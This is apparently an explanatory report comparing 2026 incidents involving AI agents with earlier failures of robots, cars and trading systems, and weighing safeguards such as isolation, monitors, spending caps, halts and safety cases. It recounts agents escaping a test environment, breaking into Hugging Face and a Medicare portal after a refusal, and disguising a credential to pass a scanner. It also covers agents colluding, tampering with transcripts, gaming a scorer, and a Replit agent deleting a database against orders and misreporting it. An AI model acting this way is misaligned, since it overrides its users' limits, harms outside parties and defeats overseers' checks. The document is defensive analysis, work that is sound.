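OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that did have working barriers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents had no direct internet connection but could download software through an internal server. They got out through previously unknown flaws in that server, found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and used them to start breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

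| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents in training exchanging messages through the server and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; they advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The server fails under the agents' traffic; responders find that agents have administrator control of it and take it offline |
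| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests after closing the routes it had found |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to its own agents |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Knight's staff generally didn't read their warning e-mails, but OpenAI's responders read the alerts, investigated and fixed what they found. They also had two weeks between the 27 June alert and the break-in, while Knight's staff had an hour and a half.

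Knight's smaller loss in October 2011 is a closer match, because Knight afterwards repaired only the system that had failed. OpenAI likewise closed particular routes and restarted the tests, and agents found a new route the next day. Such a repair is less dependable with an agent because the agent can look for a way around it, which an old trading program would not have done.

OpenAI also failed to treat some early signs as warnings. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said it had historically treated misbehaviour by its models "largely as a research question". In early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not realise how significant the agents' messages were.

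### Hundreds of agents acting together

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study how the agents behaved. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, worked at its offices for six days. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined in.

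As in the flash crash, each program was reacting to what the others did, so testing one program alone could have missed the danger. The agents were also very similar, much like the portfolio insurers' models in 1987. One internal research model powered most of them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the findings, estimates that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity.

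Trading programs affected one another only through the market, while OpenAI's agents shared discoveries and divided up the work. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the other agents information. When one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others were using it within hours.

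The E-Mini began to recover after a five-second pause in trading, and the agents' attack also faded after an interruption. Many of their runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not discover why. The interruption may not be the only reason the attack faded, because the agents had found little that helped them with their tasks, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day.

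The investigation was less independent than one by the NTSB. OpenAI set its dates, agreed on its questions with the investigators and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions without saying so. They could not run the main model themselves and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. The broad account is still fairly reliable because it rests on the agents' own messages as well as their transcripts, but the percentages are less certain.

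### Getting around a refusal

An agent can break into a system even when its task doesn't involve hacking. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

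The die-casting robot in Michigan also kept going when it met resistance, but it could only push in one direction. When a system refuses a language-model agent's request, the agent receives the refusal as more text in its input, and the next action it generates may be an attempt to get in another way.

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August but did not notify the Australian authorities until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It e-mailed an address for tips from the public, and staff noticed the message the next day. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

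OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, in which one of the company's models broke an explicit instruction. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules, which asked entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

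The same model also disguised a login credential to get it past a scanner that had been blocking it. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence. Citigroup's London desk had a similar gap in 2022, with a hard limit on each stock but none on the whole basket. OpenAI suspended internal use of the model until it had added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. It had not used such monitoring on the test runs involved in that attack.

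Ordinary business agents have also ignored instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It then reported that it could not restore the data, but Lemkin recovered them. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones. Lemkin's instruction, like the forklift manufacturer's rule about pressing the emergency stop, did not physically prevent the accident. The agent's false report, like the figure of −58,000,000 on the Citigroup trader's screen, misled a person who was trying to find out what had happened.

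### Behaviour with no earlier precedent

The older machines failed while doing the kinds of things they were built to do. Knight's router, for example, was built to send orders and sent too many. By contrast, nobody had programmed OpenAI's agents to take over the server that supplied their software. They generated that plan while trying to pass a test.

Many of the agents couldn't pass the ExploitGym test honestly. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within about four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how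 to beat this check, which OpenAI had not included.

The agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in at least 96 transcripts. All were small trials and easy to spot, but more skilful tampering could have escaped notice. The agents' reasoning was nearly always about fooling the automatic scorer and rarely about deceiving people.

OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions online, whereas the outside investigators found that learning about the scorer mattered more. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would not stop agents from attacking the scorer. Training had made this kind of cheating more likely. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing it, broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. It received a high score, which reinforced the behaviour.

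AI researchers had known about this problem for years. Russell and Norvig's textbook gives the example of a vacuum cleaner that dumps out dirt so it can collect it again. In 2016, a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. But the accident records of robots, cars and trading systems contain nothing like it. Self-driving car companies could improve their disengagement figures by testing on easy roads, but the cars did not seek out easy roads themselves.

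Machines that behave differently during a test have a partial precedent. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars could detect an emissions test and pollute less during it. Its engineers had written that software deliberately, whereas nobody programmed Claude to treat simulated and real targets differently. Mythos 5 wrote in its chain of thought that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

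This weakens the evidence from any test. A robot's stopping distance is the same whether or not an inspector is measuring it, but an agent that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave worse in real use. An agent that mistakes real use for a test may also do things it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic's newest model was the only one of the three to stop, which is encouraging, but the company warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

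### Were these ordinary security failures?

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In other words, it mainly blames the set-up of the test rather than the goals its models had learned. There is a good deal of evidence for this view, and not only in Anthropic's cases:

- Claude got in through weak passwords and pages that required no login.
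- OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login for the software server.
- A customer of the cloud company Modal had left its computers open to "anyone on the internet", as Modal's technology chief put it in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), and OpenAI's agents used them.
- The Medicare portal was an old system, and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated".

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The ASD (2026), Australia's cyber-security agency, warns of agents that take shortcuts their users did not intend, but also blames ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries. OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that an agent's setup matters. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to attack surrounding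 systems fell more than 100-fold in some cases. These results are preliminary, and they favour OpenAI's own products. Even a 100-fold reduction may leave many attempts. If one run in 100 had led to an attack before, a million runs would still lead to about 100.

Better access controls would probably have prevented most of these incidents. But OpenAI's agents also used flaws that nobody knew about, and a security gap is more dangerous when a machine is searching for one. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, a faulty program that hits the barrier by accident once a day would take about 27 years on average to get out. If 1,200 agents make 20 attempts each, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and that agent can then share the method with the others.

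Anthropic's explanation fits the Mythos 5 case fairly well, because the prompt had stated that the model could not reach anything real. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after recognising that its target was real. It is weakest for the Medicare portal and the GitHub post, where the agents got around a refusal or a direct instruction.

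## Which safeguards from the earlier systems carry over to general-purpose agents?

Access restrictions, spending limits and automatic halts carry over best, because engineers can build them outside the agent and check them without knowing how the agent works. Human supervision, test records and safety cases carry over less well, because they suited machines that did one job, changed slowly and gave people time to react. OpenAI has adopted versions of most of the old safeguards since its agents attacked Hugging Face, but mainly for training and testing its own models. Outsiders have only begun to check OpenAI's versions.

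| Safeguard | What made it work | Does that hold for general-purpose agents? | Adopted or proposed in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Engineers knew the machine's reach, and it did not look for gaps | Only with tight restrictions, because agents can look for gaps | Training without internet access |
| Narrow operating domain | The maker knew the task and the setting | Not for the model; sometimes for one product built on it | Levels of autonomy; a ban on the highest level |
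| Human supervisor | The person was attentive and had time to act | Rarely for routine steps; more often for a few important ones | Monitoring by other models; limits on unsupervised steps |
| Limits on output | The harm was countable, in shares or dollars | Yes for payments; poorly for the content of messages | Independent guards outside the model |
| Automatic halt | Stopping was safe and quick | Mostly, but a halt doesn't undo earlier actions | A central system that can stop any research task |
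| Staged release | Early stages put few people at risk | Only if the early stages are isolated | A safety review before each stage |
| Safety case | Engineers understood the design and its use | Partly | Safety cases before training runs |
| Incident reporting | Somebody noticed the failure and had to report it | Often not, because victims may not notice | Duties in California and the EU |
| Named responsible party | One company or person controlled the machine | Several companies may share control | Liability that shifts with autonomy; named managers |

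### Isolation and a narrow job

A fence protected workers because engineers knew how far the robot could reach. An agent's reach depends on network connections and passwords, which are easy to get wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains its most capable models with no live internet access. Each task runs with few permissions inside a virtual machine, software that imitates a separate computer. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out. These attempts can find gaps that no inspector thought to check, but a new model may still find one that earlier models missed. OpenAI therefore no longer relies on isolation alone.

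Isolation is harder once people use the agent for real work. An agent that handles email needs a network connection, just as a robot needed power while a worker taught it. Factories made teaching safer by slowing the arm and giving the worker an enabling switch. The equivalent for an agent is to withhold access the task doesn't require. An agent that summarises email, for example, needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them.

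Restricting an agent's access can also give it a narrow operating domain. A shop could build a refund agent with three functions: look up an order, refund up to its price, and pass the customer to an employee. The shop could test these functions much as a developer tested an Alexa skill. Giving the agent a web browser or a command line would undo the restriction.

The developer of the underlying model can't do this work for every customer. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it has to limit its force around frail people, while in a factory the most important safeguard may be a way to disable it before maintenance. The same model can likewise be harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

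In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face (2025) rank agents by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, selects functions, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code. They argue that nobody should build agents that can write and run code beyond preset constraints, because people face more risk as they give up control.

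This ranking helps describe agents but is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. A top-level programming agent may do little harm on an isolated computer that stores no passwords, and an agent with only one function can do a great deal of harm if that function transfers money.

Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, argues in the 2023 IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that regulators should define where AI systems may operate and issue permits accordingly. She also warns that models need maintenance as the world changes. One of her examples is a Cruise car that hit an articulated bus because its software estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus.

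Waymo's later safety record supports her case for boundaries, since its cars drove mostly on mapped city streets. It weakens her broader claim that such systems struggle whenever the world differs from their training data. Boundaries are harder to set for a general-purpose agent, because a regulator can list the streets a taxi may use but not every task an office worker might delegate.

The journalist Lee (2024) argues in *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry* that safety debates must be specific to be productive. The crashes in Tempe, Mountain View and San Francisco happened because of details such as a discarded position history and a steering sensor that could not tell where the driver was looking. None involved the kind of dilemma posed in the 2016 survey that Lee opens with, which asked whether a self-driving car should swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle.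 A similarly specific question for agents is whether a test is connected to the internet, and Anthropic could have avoided three break-ins by checking this.

### Who watches the agent?

An agent can take hundreds of steps while its user is doing something else. If it asks for approval at every step, the user will probably learn to click "yes" without reading, as Citigroup's trader did. Approval works better for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database.

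OpenAI uses some models to monitor others. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect a model's internal activity for each fragment of text it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. This monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

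A monitoring model avoids the automation complacency that boredom can cause in human supervisors, but it may have the same blind spots as the agent. If an agent makes a dangerous error in one task out of 100 and the monitor misses 10 per cent of these errors, one gets through every 1,000 tasks on average. If the two models are so similar that the monitor misses 80 per cent, one gets through every 125 tasks. McDermid and colleagues suggest that engineers' methods for finding common-mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at once, could help to assess AI safeguards.

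Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, propose adapting the methods safety engineers use to manage human operators. They match each item on a standard list of 12 causes of human error to an equivalent in agents. Fatigue, for example, corresponds to a task that requires more information than the agent can process. They mainly recommend designing the surrounding system so that errors do less harm, instead of only retraining the agent. A company could divide long tasks among specialised agents, have another agent look for dangerous combinations of steps, and restrict the agent's output to a simple formal language that a program can check.

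They also warned that an agent might keep rephrasing a forbidden action until it got past the rule. OpenAI's agent did something similar a year later, when it broke into Australia's Medicare portal after failing to get data elsewhere. The comparison with people has limits, because employees make different mistakes from one another and can lose their jobs for breaking rules, while a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once.

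Another proposal is to limit how long an agent can act without a person. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, suggests allowing an agent to take T steps in a row only if people already know that sequences of up to T − 1 steps carry very low risk. Osogami prefers this to rules based on the computing power used in training, such as the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because agents gain much of their reasoning ability from computation while they run. Regulators could also apply a step limit without observing everything an agent affects.

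Osogami is mainly concerned with human extinction and assumes that individual actions are harmless because developers can exclude the harmful ones. That assumption fails for an agent with a command line, because one command can delete a database or start a program that performs thousands of operations. Hundreds of agents could also share a job while each stayed within its step limit. Counting steps therefore doesn't measure danger well, though it is a reasonable way to schedule checks by a person.

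### Guards outside the model

Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or build other guardrails into it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accept that these guardrails can help but argue that nobody can show they are reliable enough. An internal guardrail relies on the same picture of the world as the rest of the model, so one mistake in that picture can make both fail. They recommend a separate guard that checks each action before it takes effect. Ideally, the guard is simple enough for engineers to understand completely, as many pre-trade controls are.

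The guard also needs enough information about the situation. A payment program has the price of an order, but a program checking requests to rewrite an essay can't determine whether the user is improving their English or plagiarising. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore expect only weak assurance for general-purpose systems. They want developers to provide connections for companies to add guards suited to their own products.

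A company could let an agent buy office supplies without giving it a card number or any passwords. The agent could only send orders to a separate payment program, which would apply the controls Knight Capital lacked.

**Spending cap.** The program blocks an order if

S + O + C > L

where S is the amount already spent that day, O is the value of open orders, C is the cost of the new order and L is the daily limit. If the limit is $2,000 and the agent has spent $1,500 and has $300 in open orders, the program blocks a $250 order. The cap should cover all the company's agents together, because 50 agents with separate $2,000 caps could spend $100,000 a day.

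**Reconciliation** checks an agent's orders against a quantity that the agent didn't enter. Suppose a manager asks for 40 boxes of paper and enters that number in the payment program. Once the agent has bought 30 boxes and ordered ten more, the program blocks any further purchases. The agent must not enter the number itself, because if it misread 40 as 400, the program would allow 400 boxes. Orders can't be reconciled with an instruction like "get enough paper for the autumn" until someone supplies a quantity.

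The program has a halt threshold, which stops the agent once it has spent $400 within ten minutes or had three orders blocked. If a fault makes the agent place a $40 order every five seconds, the threshold stops it after ten orders, in less than a minute. The cap alone would allow 50 orders. With neither control, the agent would place about 360 orders worth $14,400 before an employee noticed half an hour later. The program counts blocked orders because the agent may respond to a refusal by looking for another way to buy.

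An employee acts as a second reviewer and approves any order over $300 or from a new supplier. The employee sees the manager's original request and the payment program's figures, because the agent's summary may be wrong. If the agent places 200 orders a week and 5 per cent need approval, the employee reviews ten a week and has time to think about each one.

Together, these controls limit the loss to $2,000 a day however the agent behaves, as long as it can't find another way to pay. They don't check whether the supplier is honest or the paper fits the printer. They are also harder to apply to harm that can't be measured in money. For example, a cap on emails limits how many customers an agent can contact, but not what it tells them.

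### Stopping an agent in time

In August 2026, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem, Help Net Security reported. If staff could not show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they were to pause the activity. The activity could therefore continue for up to an hour after detection, longer than the 45 minutes in which Knight lost $460 million.

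By November, OpenAI had a much faster system, called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the servers running OpenAI's research models request permission from Control Room before they return an answer. Once someone decides to halt a task, it stops within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the servers briefly store permissions. A monitoring model can also order a halt without waiting for staff. The system is fail-safe because the servers block all requests if Control Room fails, until it recovers. At Knight's average rate of loss, 35 seconds would have cost about $6 million.

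Stopping software is usually safer than stopping a car on a motorway, but it can still cause problems. Cummings describes driverless cars that stopped when they were unsure what to do and blocked streets, sometimes for hours. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Stopping an agent also can't retract what it has already published, such as the malicious package that Claude released during Anthropic's test. A developer can stop only the models on its own servers, not copies that people have downloaded.

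### Staged release and the 30,000-task test

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already tied safeguards to two levels of capability. A model at the "High" level, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier to follow, needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level, which could create new routes, also needs them during development.

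These reviews have stopped at least one release. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But an early stage protects the public only if failures in it can't reach them. The attack on Hugging Face happened during research, and the Tempe death happened during testing.

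A company may also want to show that its agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. By the formula used earlier for car crashes (3/r), the agent would have to complete about 30,000 tasks without a failure, which would take 300 days at 100 tasks a day. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,400 tasks.

The result is valid only if the tasks are a random sample of real use, someone recognises every failure, and nothing important changes. All three conditions are difficult to meet:

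- **The version changes.** A developer that replaces its model every three months would never finish a 300-day test.
- **The mix of tasks changes.** Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 office tasks and once in 2,000 programming tasks. If programming makes up 10 per cent of the test, the average is about one failure in 17,000 tasks, which meets the target. If customers then use the agent for programming half the time, the rate rises to about one in 3,900.
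- **Testers miss failures.** An agent may wrongly report that it succeeded, or behave better because it has recognised a test.

Even an agent that met the target could fail up to 100 times a day if people gave it a million tasks a day.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain why aircraft makers can demonstrate much lower failure rates with less testing. With no other information, a system that has run for n hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another n. If engineers have studied the design and are 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours. A company can then expand use gradually, because each failure-free period justifies a longer one. Koopman objects that this puts early users at greater risk, and accepts it only when engineers had good grounds for confidence at the start. Nobody understands how a language model works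 internally well enough to provide those grounds.

Testing is even less informative when there are many different rare faults. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an example of Koopman's in which two systems each fail about once in a million uses. The first has 100 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million uses. The second has 100,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion uses. A billion test uses would reveal nearly all the faults in the first system but only about 1 per cent of those in the second, so fixing every fault found in the second would barely reduce its failure rate.

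### Safety cases before training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it did not expect to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power yet.

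According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. The Insider reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acted as an agent.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that a safety case covers use in a given context. The context of a training run is fairly clear because the developer chooses the tasks and controls the computers, so its safety case is easier to write than one for a general-purpose model that millions of people will use in different ways. But OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the model by employees or customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI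 models safer*.

McDermid and colleagues describe a scheme in which a developer can base a safety case on the argument that a model is unable to cause an unacceptable outcome, that controls would prevent one, or that the model could cause one but is trustworthy. The argument from inability gets weaker as models improve. The argument from trustworthiness is the hardest to support, for the reasons Bloomfield and Rushby give. That leaves controls, which engineers can test more directly.

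Bloomfield and Rushby also want the argument itself to have no gaps, with any remaining doubts stated and shown to pose negligible risk. Koopman argues that nobody can fully predict an open world, so the case for a complex system such as a self-driving car can't be a strict proof. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the argument can still be strict when some of its parts are incompletely known. The developer then has to consider each weakness and either monitor it or accept it as a known risk.

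OpenAI's managers would be judging their own company's training runs, which are expensive to stop. Knight's compliance staff also reviewed their own firm's controls and missed the faulty router. In December 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold, but it did not say who would enforce this. It suggested basing the thresholds partly on how well a model predicts text. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, and scores are hard to compare between companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

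### Reports and audits

People usually notice the damage from a car crash, but the victims of an agent's break-in may not know about it, so the developer's records matter more. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. This would address the false outputs that investigators found in transcripts after the Hugging Face attack.

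California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include losing control of a model in a way that injures or kills someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A break-in that only exposes data may not qualify.

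The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Its voluntary Code of Practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure. By comparison, OpenAI notified Australia of the Medicare break-in 29 days after recording it.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it would comply with both sets of rules. The framework applies OpenAI's risk assessments to released models, but to internal models only in some cases, for risks from getting around oversight. This limit matters because an unreleased research model powered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

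Requirements for outside audits are weaker. California's law makes large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. The EU code calls for independent evaluation, with exceptions. OpenAI went further in November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove findings just because they are unfavourable.

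These terms still fall short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers get some warning of what may be missing.

### Who answers for an agent

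Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy for agents, modelled on Britain's law for self-driving cars. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user remains largely liable for harm. Responsibility starts to shift to developers at levels 3 and 4, and they carry most of it at level 5, where the agent decides and acts with little human involvement. The policy group also recommends compulsory logs of agents' decisions and a form of insurance in which insurers pay victims first, then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

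This would avoid blaming a user who had no real chance to step in, but it is harder to apply to agents than to cars. A British self-driving car will have one company responsible for how it drives. With an agent, one company may train the model, another build the product and a third give it access to customer records. A user can also change the level by switching off approval requests. Interface acknowledges that dividing responsibility among so many parties is difficult. The logs would therefore need to record who gave the agent each permission, as well as what it did.

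Within OpenAI, the September guidelines would make the senior managers in charge of a training run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident. IT之家 reports that this would count in their performance reviews. But a performance review is internal to the company and gives people harmed by an agent no right to compensation.
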